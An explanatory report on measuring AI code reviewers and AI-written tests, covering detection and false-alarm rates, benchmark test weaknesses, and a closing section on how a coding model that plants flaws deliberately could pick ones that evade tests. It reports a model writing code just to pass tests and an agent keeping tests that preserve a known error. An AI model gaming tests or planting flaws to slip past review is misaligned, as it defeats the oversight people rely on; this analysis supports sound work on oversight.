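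None of the experiments gave reviewers much chance to object to a change because it had no good reason to be there. The code in both experiments by Braz and colleagues was self-contained, belonged to no existing project and had no author participants could ask. The rates of 3% to 65% are therefore weak evidence of how often a reviewer who knows the project would object on those grounds. The ability to spot unjustified changes is the main argument for keeping a person in the process, but it depends on the reviewer knowing what the change was supposed to do and having time to think about it.

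## How much AI reviewers catch

People don't have time to carefully read everything a busy coding model writes, but another AI system can review every change. In 2026 tests on short pieces of code with a clear specification, most of the models tested caught more than 90% of the flaws, though many also rejected a lot of sound code. On real changes to large projects, the best systems caught about a third of the known flaws in one study and two fifths in another.

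### Detection and false alarms

A reviewer's detection rate is the share of flawed changes that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of changes without flaws that it flags. Neither rate means much without the other, because a reviewer can get a 100% detection rate by rejecting every change, or a 0% false alarm rate by approving every change, without reading the code.

A reviewer that flags 90% of flawed changes doesn't help the developer find them if it also flags 90% of sound ones. If it flags only 1% of sound changes, a flawed change is 90 times as likely to be flagged as a sound one. Measuring both rates requires testing the reviewer on sound code too, ideally code that does the same job as the flawed code. The experiments by Braz and colleagues did not include sound code.

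### Twelve models and 114 hardware designs

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) measured both rates for 12 AI models reviewing Verilog, a hardware description language. Engineers use it to specify how a digital circuit behaves, and software then turns that description into a chip layout. They usually test the code by simulating the circuit, which can be slow, so a reviewer that could find bugs by reading the code would save time.

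Each of the 114 designs in the benchmark has a specification, a correct version and a buggy version. In 97 designs, the bug is a mistake an AI model made when trying to write the code. In the other 17, engineers inserted the bug by hand. The correct version passes the design's tests in simulation and the buggy one fails them. The reviewing model saw the specification and one version, which was 6 to 134 lines long. It had to judge the version correct or buggy without running it, or abstain.

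Results for six of the models show how little the detection rate reveals by itself.

| Model | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.1% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.7% | 41.2% |

Eleven of the twelve models detected at least 96% of the bugs, so they differed mainly in how many correct designs they rejected. GPT-4.1 detected slightly more of the bugs than Claude Haiku 5.5, but it rejected 67 of the 114 correct designs, while Haiku rejected two. Altogether, the models missed 59 bugs and raised 325 false alarms.

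A model can also reject buggy code for the wrong reason. Mahmud had other AI models check the explanations behind all 1,309 detections, and a person then checked the ones those models judged false. About 94% of all the explanations identified the real defect. Llama 3.3 did much worse. It flagged 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explained only 41% of them. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a design whose circuit reset at the wrong time, but they objected to legal syntax and never mentioned the reset, so a developer who followed their advice would have left the bug in place.

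These detection rates do not show whether AI reviewers find flaws that tests miss, because every bug in the benchmark makes its design fail tests. The bugs also came from the older Qwen2.5-Coder models, and a more capable model may make mistakes that are harder to see.

### Mutants are easier to spot than real bugs

For 42 of the designs, Mahmud had both a real AI-written bug and a mutant of the same correct code. Twelve models reviewed each one, giving 504 verdicts on real bugs and 504 on mutants. The models missed the bug in 28 of the verdicts on real bugs (5.6%) but in only 9 of those on mutants (1.8%). They wrongly flagged the correct versions at about the same rate in both runs, 22% and 21%.

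The difference remains without Llama 3.3, a weak model that accounted for 9 of the 28 missed real bugs and 4 of the 9 missed mutants. Excluding it, the miss rates would be 4.1% for real bugs and 1.1% for mutants. Of the 12 models, 10 missed fewer mutants than real bugs. The three-to-one ratio is still rough, because all the models reviewed the same 42 bugs and a few especially hard ones could account for many of the misses.

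Mahmud suggests that a mutant changes one visible element of the code, such as an operator, while an AI-written bug sits in code that a model generated to look right. This would also explain why reviewers differ from tests, which detected mutants and real faults about equally often in Andrews and colleagues' study of the Space program. A test runs the code, so its result doesn't depend on how natural the code looks, but a reader may notice an odd comparison in otherwise tidy code.

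Testing only on mutants therefore makes review look easier than it is. These 12 models had a detection rate of 98.2% for mutants and 94.4% for real bugs on the same designs, so they missed real bugs about three times as often.

Wrong labels can distort the results even more. Mahmud started with 120 designs, but in six of them the version labeled buggy worked the same as the correct one and failed only because of simulator quirks. These six were the hardware counterpart of equivalent mutants and produced 59 of the 118 apparent misses, so keeping them would have doubled the miss count.

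### Why AI reviewers reject sound code

Mahmud found three common reasons why models rejected correct designs. The models misapplied the rules of the language, invented requirements that were not in the specification, or treated legal syntax as improper.

Older models reviewing ordinary software also tended to reject correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, correct and buggy Python solutions to more than 700 programming tasks. When asked only for a yes or no, the models rejected between 25% and 75% of the correct solutions, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

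Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for these false alarms by their main complaint. In 48% of them, the model claimed a general error in the logic, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In another 14%, the model added a requirement, and in 12% it misread a requirement it was given. In 13%, it wrongly reported a mistake at a boundary. This would be like a reviewer insisting that the online shop's correct rule of "50 or more" should be "more than 50". Complaints about style or speed were rare.

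Asking models for more detail made some of them stricter. On the largest set of tasks, GPT-4o missed 19 bugs and raised 184 false alarms when asked only for a yes or no answer. When Jin and Chen also asked it to explain and fix any problem, it missed almost no bugs but raised 451 false alarms.

Mahmud found that asking for reasons could instead reduce false alarms if the model gave them before its verdict. GPT-4.1's false alarm rate fell from 59% to 19% when it was told to trace the code step by step and give its reasons first. The rate stayed at about 60% when it was told to trace the code but give its verdict first. In 15 of Mahmud's cases, a model gave a verdict and then reached the opposite conclusion in its explanation. When the model gave its reasons first, all 15 verdicts were right. Jin and Chen's prompts also put the verdict first, which may be why longer answers didn't help in their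 tests.

GPT-4.1 improved partly by becoming more lenient, since its share of missed bugs rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, cut its false alarm rate from 39% to 16%, while its share of missed bugs stayed at 3.5%. The best models already had few false alarms and changed little.

Some false alarms point to real defects. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) examined how Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models reviewed proposed bug fixes, some correct and others plausible but wrong. The models rejected 27 correct fixes. In 18 cases, they pointed out a real defect that the project's official fix also had, and they described a nonexistent defect in only one. The benchmark counted all 27 rejections as errors, but a developer would probably have wanted to know about many of the defects they reported.

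An AI reviewer can also name a defect and still approve the change. At one setting, Claude Haiku accepted 28 wrong fixes, but it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. A team that merged every approved change without reading the comments would have missed those 16 warnings.

### Reviewing real changes

A typical change to a large project has no complete specification and may depend on code in files it doesn't touch. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measures bug detection under these conditions. It uses 174 pull requests (proposed sets of code changes), each with one known defect, from 11 open-source Python projects. The researchers started with bugs that developers had reported and fixed, then traced each one back to the pull request that had introduced the faulty lines.

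They tested four models, either with a single review or with repeated rounds in which the model criticised and revised its own review. They also tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google. They counted a defect as detected if at least one of the AI reviewer's comments identified it. Three other AI models judged this separately, and the detection rates below are averages of their results.

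| Reviewer | Single review | After revising its review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 33% |
| GPT-5 mini | 23% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 22% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7% | 13% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 8% | not tested |

After revision, the two best reviewers found 46% and 49% of the defects labelled high severity, compared with about 26% of those labelled medium.

A detection rate of one third is more impressive than it sounds. Developers had already merged these changes, so the project's tests and any human review had presumably missed nearly all of the defects. The AI reviewers also saw only the title, the description and the changed lines, and could not run anything, so some defects may have been impossible for them to find. On the other hand, the bug reports and fixes are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

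Pereira and colleagues included no sound code changes, so they could not calculate a false alarm rate. They instead reported the share of comments that were useful, but that share depended heavily on the judge. One AI judge considered 98% of GPT-5 mini's comments useful, while another considered 42% of the same comments useful. Three experienced developers also disagreed when they sorted 60 comments into three categories. Each pair agreed on only 48% to 75% of the comments. A reviewer can also make mostly useful comments and still miss most defects. On average, the judges considered 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments useful, but it found only 8% of the known defects.

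### A steep drop from synthetic to real changes

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) compared five models on 100 synthetic changes and 50 real pull requests. The synthetic changes were made with 13 mutation operators, which introduced mistakes such as a wrong comparison or a missing security check. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 score of 0.85 on the synthetic changes and 0.07 on the real ones. The other four models' scores also dropped by more than 90%.

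The 0.07 is probably much too low. The real pull requests were bug fixes, and Kumar and colleagues automatically labelled the lines each fix removed or changed as buggy. They do not describe reversing the fixes before review. If the models saw the fixes as submitted, a reviewer could lose marks for correctly finding nothing wrong. They also acknowledge that they may have labelled some routine tidying as bugs.

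The paper's second benchmark had 50 pull requests from other projects and 136 problems that people had selected as worth reporting. Claude Haiku 4.5 found 41% of the problems, and 33% of its comments matched one of them, for an F1 score of 0.36. That is far below the 0.85 on synthetic changes, so real changes do seem much harder, but the drop is smaller than in the headline result.

Size may explain part of the remaining gap. The median synthetic change was 5 lines long, and the median real change was 117. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.66 on changes under 10 lines and 0.04 on changes over 150. But every change over 40 lines was a real one, with the doubtful labels, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from the other differences between real and synthetic changes. Kumar and colleagues did the work as part of VibeOps, an automated code review platform, and used its prompt for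 all five models.

### Why the rates differ

The four studies produced very different detection rates.

| Study | What the models reviewed | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmud | Short hardware designs with specifications | 74% to 100% | 2% to 59% |
| Jin and Chen, yes-or-no prompt | Short Python solutions with task descriptions | 60% to 98% | 25% to 75% |
| Pereira and colleagues | Real pull requests with one known defect each | 7% to 34% | not measured |
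| Kumar and colleagues, second benchmark | Real pull requests with problems selected by people | 22% and 41% | not measured |

Two models appear in more than one study, and their detection rates differ widely between studies, so differences between the models are not the main reason the results vary. Gemma 4 31B detected 96.5% of the bugs in the hardware designs but only 14% of the defects in the Python pull requests, or 22% after revising its review. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 97% of the hardware bugs but only 22% of the problems in Kumar and colleagues' second benchmark.

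The scoring rules also differ, but this explains little of the gap. Mahmud's models only had to call the code buggy, whereas the reviewers of pull requests had to name a particular problem. When Mahmud counted only detections with a correct explanation, the 12 models still detected 90% of the bugs.

Most of the difference probably comes from the task itself. A model given 30 lines of code and a full specification can check each line against it. With a pull request, the model has to infer what the code should do from a short description, and the defect may lie in how the change affects code elsewhere. The flaws also differed, since tests had caught every bug in the hardware designs, while the defects in the Python projects had gone unnoticed until someone reported them.

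An AI reviewer can also approve a mistake because it doesn't know the project. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) covers reviews of instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work in a project. Two AI tools that wrote detailed reviews raised fewer than 4% of the concerns that people did. In one case, an AI reviewer had praised the folder structure in the instructions, but a person pointed out that they referred to a folder that did not exist. These files are not program code, but the example supports keeping a reviewer who knows the project.

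A team that gives its coding model small tasks with precise specifications might see detection rates closer to those for the hardware designs. For ordinary changes to a large codebase, a detection rate of one third is a more realistic starting estimate, although the strongest models of late 2026 may do better than those in the studies.

### When flawed changes are rare

Even a reviewer with a high detection rate can give a team mostly false alarms, because sound changes usually far outnumber flawed ones. Suppose a coding model submits 10,000 changes, of which 10 are flawed (both numbers are made up). Suppose the AI reviewer matches the average of Mahmud's 12 models on the 42 designs, detecting 94.4% of flawed changes and wrongly flagging 22% of sound ones.

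- It flags 10 × 0.944, or about 9, of the flawed changes.
- It flags 9,990 × 0.22, or about 2,200, of the sound ones.

If *p* is the share of changes that are flawed, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of flagged changes that are really flawed is

*pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In this example, 0.43% of the flagged changes are flawed, or about 1 in 234. The flags are somewhat informative, since flawed changes make up 1 in 1,000 of all changes but only about 1 in 14,000 of those the reviewer did not flag. But somebody has to go through 2,200 flagged changes to find nine flaws, which would take one person about nine working weeks at ten minutes per change.

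In most of those checks, the person would find nothing wrong. Mahmud warns that engineers who receive too many false alarms will start to ignore them. The person also has to recognise a real flaw when one comes up, and experiments by Braz and colleagues show that people often don't, especially if the AI reviewer gave the wrong reason for flagging it.

A better reviewer changes the result a great deal, mostly through its false alarm rate.

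| Reviewer with the rates of | Flawed changes flagged (of 10) | Sound changes flagged (of 9,990) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | about 10 | about 5,870 | 1 in 600 |
| The 12-model average on 42 designs | about 9 | about 2,200 | 1 in 234 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | about 10 | about 175 | 1 in 19 |

The false alarm rate would have to be below 0.1% for even half of the flags to be right. Mahmud's experiment is too small to show that any model achieves this. A reviewer that raised no false alarms on 114 correct designs could still raise them on about 3% of correct designs in the long run.

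The results depend just as much on how common flaws are. If only one of the 10,000 changes were flawed, about 1 flag in 2,300 would be right. Ordinary bugs are presumably much more common than 1 in 1,000, so in practice many more flags would lead to something worth fixing. But a team looking for rare sabotage would have to pick it out from the ordinary bugs as well as the false alarms. The example also assumes that the reviewer detects planted flaws as often as accidental ones, which these studies did not test.

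Using several AI reviewers can reduce false alarms, but only if they make different mistakes. Mahmud had three models review each design five times with some randomness. Each model gave the same verdict all five times on 93% to 94% of the designs, and taking the majority did not improve accuracy. Combining different models worked better. A team that rejected a design only when Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both called it buggy would miss 4 of the 114 bugs and reject one correct design. In the example, that rate would mean about 88 false alarms instead of 2,200. That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single false alarm, and the true number could easily be several hundred.

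Different models also miss some of the same problems. In the comparison by Kumar and colleagues, all five models missed every labelled problem in 19 of the 150 changes. The formula for independent reviewers therefore overestimates how much a group of AI reviewers will catch, as it does for human reviewers.

### Serious flaws that AI audits found

AI systems have also found serious flaws that tests and people had missed for years. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. In *PHP2Shell*, Constantin (2026) reports that the flaws let an attacker run code on almost any PHP server without logging in. The security firm Calif had found one in August with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit of PHP's source code that OpenAI funded. Researchers at Wiz, a security company owned by Google, later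 found both independently, using models from OpenAI and Google.

Sabin (2026) reports in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* that the flaws had existed for decades. Researchers had already suspected a problem in 2024 but could not work out how to exploit it until AI models helped, according to a BBC correspondent cited by Tredger (2026) in *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call*.

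*wp2shell* (2026) describes a similar discovery. In July, a security team used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a critical flaw in the core of WordPress, the widely used website software. The search took about ten hours and cost about $25 in computing. The flaw was the first of its kind in WordPress's core in almost a decade.

These cases show that AI reviewers can find flaws that the usual checks miss, which the hardware benchmark could not show. They do not provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the same audits missed or how many other audits found nothing. Calif cautioned that no model could yet find "all bugs" from simple prompts, and said that its own knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more than the choice of model. Sabin notes that many AI-generated vulnerability reports have turned out to be minor bugs or false alarms.

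An audit also differs from the routine review of a change. The auditors chose an important target, could spend hours on it and brought their own expertise. They could confirm a suspected vulnerability by demonstrating an attack in a test environment, which weeds out false alarms. Many harmful changes can't be confirmed this way. For example, an attack can't show whether the online shop should charge for delivery on orders of exactly 50.

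## Tests written by coding models and tests used to grade them

A test can catch a wrong delivery fee on orders of exactly 50, but only if whoever writes the test knows the shop's policy. Coding models now often write the tests. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 6,728 successful fixes that 18 models had made to real Python projects and found that 81.5% of the fixes added or changed tests.

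If a model writes both the code and its tests, both can contain the same mistake, in which case the tests will pass. An outside test suite, such as a benchmark's, avoids that problem but may not check every part of the task. In a 2026 audit covering five benchmarks, about a third of the solutions that had passed the tests broke a requirement of the task.

### How thorough agents' tests are

Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, compared tests written by coding agents with tests written by people on 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust. They removed each project's own tests and had three agents write new ones: Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5), Cursor (Grok 4.6) and Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol). They then ran the original tests and the three new suites on the same mutants, up to 120 per project. The mutation scores were as follows.

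| Size of project | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 lines | 86.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% | 67.4% |
| 1,000 to 5,000 lines | 81.7% | 78.6% | 73.1% | 61.6% |
| 5,000 to 10,000 lines | 75.2% | 64.7% | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| All 240 projects | 81.8% | 77.6% | 72.4% | 62.5% |

The agents' lead was smaller on larger projects, and on the largest ones Codex did no better than people. Even those projects are small by industrial standards. Pasternak and colleagues also note that companies often have more mature tests than the open-source projects in their sample, so the agents' lead might be smaller in industry.

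Much of the lead came from writing more tests. Claude Code typically wrote more than seven times as many tests as people had, and its tests covered an average of 2.2 lines of code each, compared with 8.5 for tests written by people. Codex wrote far fewer tests, which covered an average of 11.6 lines each.

The agents in this experiment could read the program and run their tests on it. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only a written specification (median length about 5,600 words) and asked for a complete test suite. The benchmark covers 165 command-line applications with an average of 74 mutants each, and each mutant breaks a single requirement in the specification.

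Claude Opus 5 did best of the six models, but its tests killed only 55.5% of the mutants. GPT-6 Astra's tests killed 50.1%, and the other four models scored between 19% and 38%. The agents had understood the specifications. Of the tests Opus 5 wrote, 96% passed on the correct program. It was also much better at building the software than at testing it, since the applications it wrote from the same specifications passed 92% of the benchmark's own tests.

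Catching many of the missed mutants required a combination of inputs that the agent had not tried. For example, one specification required a search command to accept several files, and a mutant ignored the second file. Opus 5 wrote a test with two files and killed the mutant, but GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with only one. Letting Sol run the correct program barely changed its score (38.1%, up from 37.7%), so unclear specifications probably did not cause the misses.

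The two models tested in both experiments scored much lower on TestSuiteBench than in the comparison with people. Opus 5 scored 56% instead of 82%, and Sol scored 38% instead of 72%. The models had no code to read on TestSuiteBench, which may explain part of the drop, but the mutants also differed. Pasternak and colleagues used standard mutation operators throughout the code. Egashira and colleagues selected mutants that few tests would detect, and 73% of them failed exactly one test in a reference suite that typically had hundreds. The 44.5% of mutants that survived Opus 5's tests therefore can't be compared with the 12.5% that survived at Google.

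Models from three different companies wrote tests that missed many of the same mutants. Egashira and colleagues combined the tests written by Opus 5, Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 41% of the mutants still survived. If the three models had missed mutants independently, only about 18% would have survived all three suites.

### Why a high score can hide a shared mistake

These experiments measured whether tests detect changes to a correct or existing program. A model that tests its own new code has a further problem, because the code may already be wrong.

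Suppose a model misreads the online shop's policy and writes a program that charges the delivery fee on orders of exactly 50. It then writes tests for orders of 20, 50 and 80. The test for 50 repeats the mistake and expects the fee, so all three tests pass. A mutant that waives the fee for orders of "50 or more" would be correct, but it fails the test at 50, so a mutation tool counts it as killed.

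Such a suite could get a perfect mutation score and still hinder a developer who later corrected the rule, because the correction would make a test fail.

Pasternak and colleagues found a case of this in a geometry library that calculated the area of a circle as 2πr², twice the correct value. Codex recognised the error while planning its tests, but its finished test still required an area of 8π for a circle of radius 2. Codex was told to leave the program unchanged and finish with every test passing, so it could not have included a correct test for the area, but it could have left the test out. In 75 of 675 recorded runs (11.1%), Codex kept an expectation that preserved an error or no longer checked what the test was meant to check. The recordings cover only Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, so other agents may do this more or less often.

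In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much worse a model's tests are when it has already written faulty code. They had models solve three sets of Python tasks and collected the programs that gave wrong answers. They discarded any that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests, which left the faults that were harder to find.

Five models then wrote tests under two conditions. In the first, the faulty program was already in the conversation as the model's own answer, and the researchers asked the model to test it. In the second, the model saw only the task description in a new conversation. The tests caught about 14% of the faults in the first condition and 25% in the second, and all five models did worse when they had the code.

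Coverage gave no hint of the difference. Under both conditions, the tests ran between 95% and 99% of the lines on average.

This is probably because the models took their expected results from the code. Konstantinou and colleagues counted a fault as triggered if a test used an input on which the faulty program and a correct one gave different results. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the fewest faults but detected the most. Tests written with the code in view triggered faults more often, but then expected the wrong answer.

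Models that saw the task description along with the code detected only 1.9 percentage points more faults than models that saw the code alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. Asking the models to reason step by step or to check their own tests did not close the gap either.

*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) found that models wrote the most effective tests when given both the description and correct code, but did better with the description alone than with incorrect code. Someone who doesn't yet know whether new code is correct can't use this result to decide whether to show it to the model.

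Starting a new conversation doesn't make the tests fully independent. Tests that models wrote from the description alone still missed three quarters of the faults. Some of those faults were hard to trigger. Others may have come from an ambiguous description that a model would misread the same way twice, and the experiment does not distinguish these two causes.

Agents mostly write their tests after the code. Goel and colleagues could trace the order of events in 5,439 fixes that included tests. In 52% of these fixes, the agent wrote all of its tests after finishing the code for the fix, and it wrote at least one test beforehand in only 17%. A record of a test failing before the fix and passing afterwards is the simplest evidence that the test can detect the bug, and only 8.7% of the fixes contained one.

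### Code that the task did not need

Goel and colleagues also measured how well agents' tests check the different parts of a fix. They removed one block of changed code at a time, reran the benchmark's tests, and counted the block as needed if a test failed. They then put 1,962 mutants into the code that agents wrote for 271 tasks and recorded which tests detected them.

| Tests | Mutants killed in needed code | Mutants killed in unneeded code | Mutants killed overall |
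|---|---|---|---|
| Added or changed by the agents | 73.2% | 31.2% | 68.1% |
| The benchmark's own | 83.4% | 31.2% | 77.1% |

The agents' tests improved on the projects' earlier tests. The existing tests in the same files killed only 45.6% of the mutants. The agents' tests also killed 102 mutants that the benchmark's tests missed.

Both sets of tests did much worse on unneeded code. For the benchmark's tests, this is partly by definition, because code counts as unneeded only if those tests still pass without it. The definition doesn't depend on the agents' tests, so their low rate is more informative. Agents seem to write tests for what the task asked them to do and mostly leave their other changes untested. The 31.2% rate is based on 237 mutants, so it is less precise than the rate for needed code.

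When Goel and colleagues ran further checks on the unneeded blocks, 89% of them changed the program's behaviour on some input, for example by suppressing an error. This matters because code that goes beyond the task gets the least testing. Human developers also write unneeded code. On average, about 11% of the code blocks in an agent's fix were unneeded, compared with 14% in the original developers' fixes.

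### Benchmark tests that accept wrong solutions

A benchmark's tests resemble the tests a customer might use to decide whether to accept a program. The model does not write them and usually can't see them. SWE-bench, one of the best-known benchmarks for coding models, takes its tasks from bug reports in 12 Python projects. A solution counts as correct if it passes the tests that accompanied the developers' own fix. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of these tasks that professional developers screened for quality.

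*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) re-examined solutions by three coding tools that SWE-bench Verified had accepted. On average, 7.8% of them failed other tests that the projects' developers had already written. SWE-bench had missed these failures because it ran only the test files that the developers had edited in their fix.

Wang and colleagues then had a language model write tests to look for differences between each accepted solution and the developers' fix, and found them in 29.6% of the solutions. A difference is not necessarily a mistake, so they examined 77 of these cases by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. From this they estimated that about 11% of all accepted solutions were wrong.

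In one example, a mathematics library wrongly rejected valid coordinates as imaginary whenever a certain setting was off. The developers corrected the check, but a coding tool's solution skipped it whenever the setting was off, so the library would accept coordinates that really were imaginary. This solution passed because none of the benchmark's tests used an imaginary coordinate with the setting off.

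Software maintainers may apply a stricter standard than correctness. Goel and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which maintainers would have declined to merge roughly half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench's tests.

In *Lolbench*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to close such gaps before testing any agents. Their benchmark has 100 tasks, each based on a published proposal for a major change to a large system such as the programming language Python. To see how well the projects' own tests could detect wrong solutions, they had language models deliberately write 1,688 of them. Each broke a stated requirement, for example by using the wrong default value, but still passed the tests for the system's existing features. Peng and colleagues call these mutants, although each is a complete solution and may differ from the correct one by more than one small edit.

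The original tests for the new features killed 1,031 of the mutants, or 61.08%. The other 39% would have counted as correct. Peng and colleagues then used coding agents to write 754 more tests, which raised the number killed to 1,620, or 95.97%.

The first percentage is more informative. Of the added tests, 622 were written specifically to kill mutants that had survived, so a high score on those mutants was almost guaranteed. The 96% does not show how well the tests would catch wrong solutions that nobody had thought of.

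In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that such solutions are common. They audited 4,487 solutions by recent models that had passed the tests of five benchmarks. For each solution, an AI auditor listed the task's requirements, looked for any that the code seemed to break and wrote a test for each suspected fault. A test counted only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it and the model's solution failed it. A second AI agent then checked that the task actually required the tested behaviour.

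The audit rejected 1,545 of the solutions, or 34.4%. The rate varied greatly between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Accepted solutions | Share that the audit rejected |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |

DeepSWE accounts for four fifths of the rejected solutions, so the overall figure mostly reflects that benchmark. Its tests were written by hand to avoid the weaknesses of SWE-bench's, but its tasks are also much longer and have more requirements to miss. On SWE-bench Verified, the 7.6% is not far from Wang and colleagues' estimate, which used different models and a different method. An AI system decided what each task required, and people might dispute some of its decisions.

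Most tasks leave room for honest oversights, but some solutions seem to have been written just to pass the tests. In one DeepSWE task, the tests checked that one compressed file was smaller than another. A model's code cut the end off the first file when it was too large, which passed the tests but left the file unreadable.

Yao and colleagues compared their audit with SWE-ABS, an existing method for strengthening a benchmark's tests in advance, partly by killing mutants of the reference solution. On three of the benchmarks, its tests caught only 9.9% of the solutions that the full audit had rejected. A version of the audit that read only a few of the models' solutions to each task before writing tests caught 72.4%, but only about half of the solutions it rejected had also failed the full audit. They attribute this mainly to unclear task descriptions.

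Reading a solution first therefore helped these auditors, but it made tests worse in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues. The two results are compatible. The auditors read the code to decide what to test, but they took the expected answer from the task description and confirmed it on a reference solution. The models in the other experiment had no reference solution and seem to have taken the expected answer from the code. Most software projects don't have a reference solution either, because a team with a correct program would not need to write another.

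### Benchmark tests that reject correct solutions

Outside tests can also reject correct code. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop using SWE-bench Verified to measure its most capable models. It had audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions.

According to The Decoder, some of the tests required particular implementation details, and others checked functions that the task had not mentioned. The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks that OpenAI audited, though The Decoder reports it as a share of the whole benchmark. The audited tasks with such tests number about 82 of the benchmark's 500, so at least 16% of the benchmark is affected. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

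OpenAI looked at tasks that models often failed, and Wang and colleagues looked at solutions that had passed. One would expect to find unfair tests in the first sample and weak tests in the second, so neither gives an error rate for all solutions. Together they show that the same benchmark can reject correct solutions and accept wrong ones, even after professional developers have screened it. A failed test is therefore a reason to examine the code, but it does not prove that the code is wrong.

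### What "all tests pass" establishes

When a model's code passes the model's own tests, the code does what the model expected on the inputs the model chose. This rules out many slips, such as crashes or calculations that differ from what the model intended. If the tests also kill most mutants, they will help catch bugs introduced by later changes. But even with a high mutation score, they provide little evidence that the model understood the task, because the same misunderstanding can affect both the code and the tests.

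When the code passes an outside test suite, it meets the requirements that the suite checks. As with an AI reviewer's flags, what a pass is worth also depends on how common mistakes are. If *w* is the share of a model's solutions that are wrong, *e* the share of wrong solutions that pass the tests and *c* the share of correct ones that pass, then the share of accepted solutions that are wrong is

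*we* ÷ (*we* + (1 − *w*)*c*)

Suppose that every correct solution passes and that wrong ones pass 39% of the time, as the mutants did on LoLBench's original tests. If half of a model's solutions are wrong, 28% of those accepted will be wrong. If only a tenth are wrong, 4% of those accepted will be. A passing result is therefore much more trustworthy when the model seldom makes mistakes, but how often it makes them has to be estimated from something other than those tests.

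If models' own mistakes were as easy to catch as the mutants, the 28% would fall to about 4% with LoLBench's strengthened tests, which only 4% of the mutants passed. The poor results of SWE-ABS suggest that models' own mistakes are harder to catch.

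## What changes when the flaw is deliberate

Almost all the rates so far are for flaws that nobody picked because they were hard to notice. A saboteur can pick flaws that way, so a test suite that misses 5% of mutants could miss deliberate flaws much more often.

### Random failure and malice

Computer security researchers have long distinguished between systems that fail by accident and systems that somebody wants to fail. Anderson and Needham (1995) explained the difference in *Programming Satan's Computer*, an essay about cryptographic protocols, which are exchanges of messages that computers use to check each other's identity. Researchers kept finding flaws in well-known protocols, sometimes years after publication, even though a protocol may involve only two to five messages.

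Anderson and Needham argued that cryptographic protocols are hard to get right because a hostile opponent can alter messages at will. The designer is in effect programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They called this Satan's computer and contrasted it with Murphy's, where things go wrong by accident.

Suppose a bad cable garbles one message in a million, and a protocol fails only if one particular message changes in one particular way. The cable will almost never cause that failure, so an engineer who has to worry only about bad cables can ignore it. An opponent who controls the network can cause the failure every time, so the cable's error rate is no longer useful for estimating the risk.

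The comparison with sabotaged code is imperfect. In Anderson and Needham's essay, the opponent controls the whole network and attacks an honest designer's work from outside. A coding model that plants a flaw writes the code itself, but other people test and review that code before it goes into the finished product. The essay therefore supports only the point that a failure rate measured under accidental conditions doesn't apply under malicious ones. It doesn't show that a saboteur would usually succeed.

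### From an average to a choice

Applied to tests, the argument has four steps:

1. Some small harmful changes survive the tests.
2. A survival rate is an average over changes that a tool picked without regard to the tests.
3. A saboteur picks its own change and may take the tests into account.
4. The survival rate therefore puts no upper limit on the saboteur's chance of success.

Suppose 1,000 small changes would harm the online shop, and its tests catch 950 of them. A change picked at random has a 5% chance of passing the tests. A saboteur who knew which 50 changes the tests miss could pick one of those and be certain it would pass. Most saboteurs would be somewhere in between, recognising some of the 50 but also mistaking some of the other 950 for changes that would pass.

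| Share of survivors recognised | Share of other changes mistaken for survivors | Chance that the chosen change survives |
|---|---|---|
| No knowledge of the tests | No knowledge of the tests | 5% |
| 80% | 50% | 8% |
| 80% | 10% | 30% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

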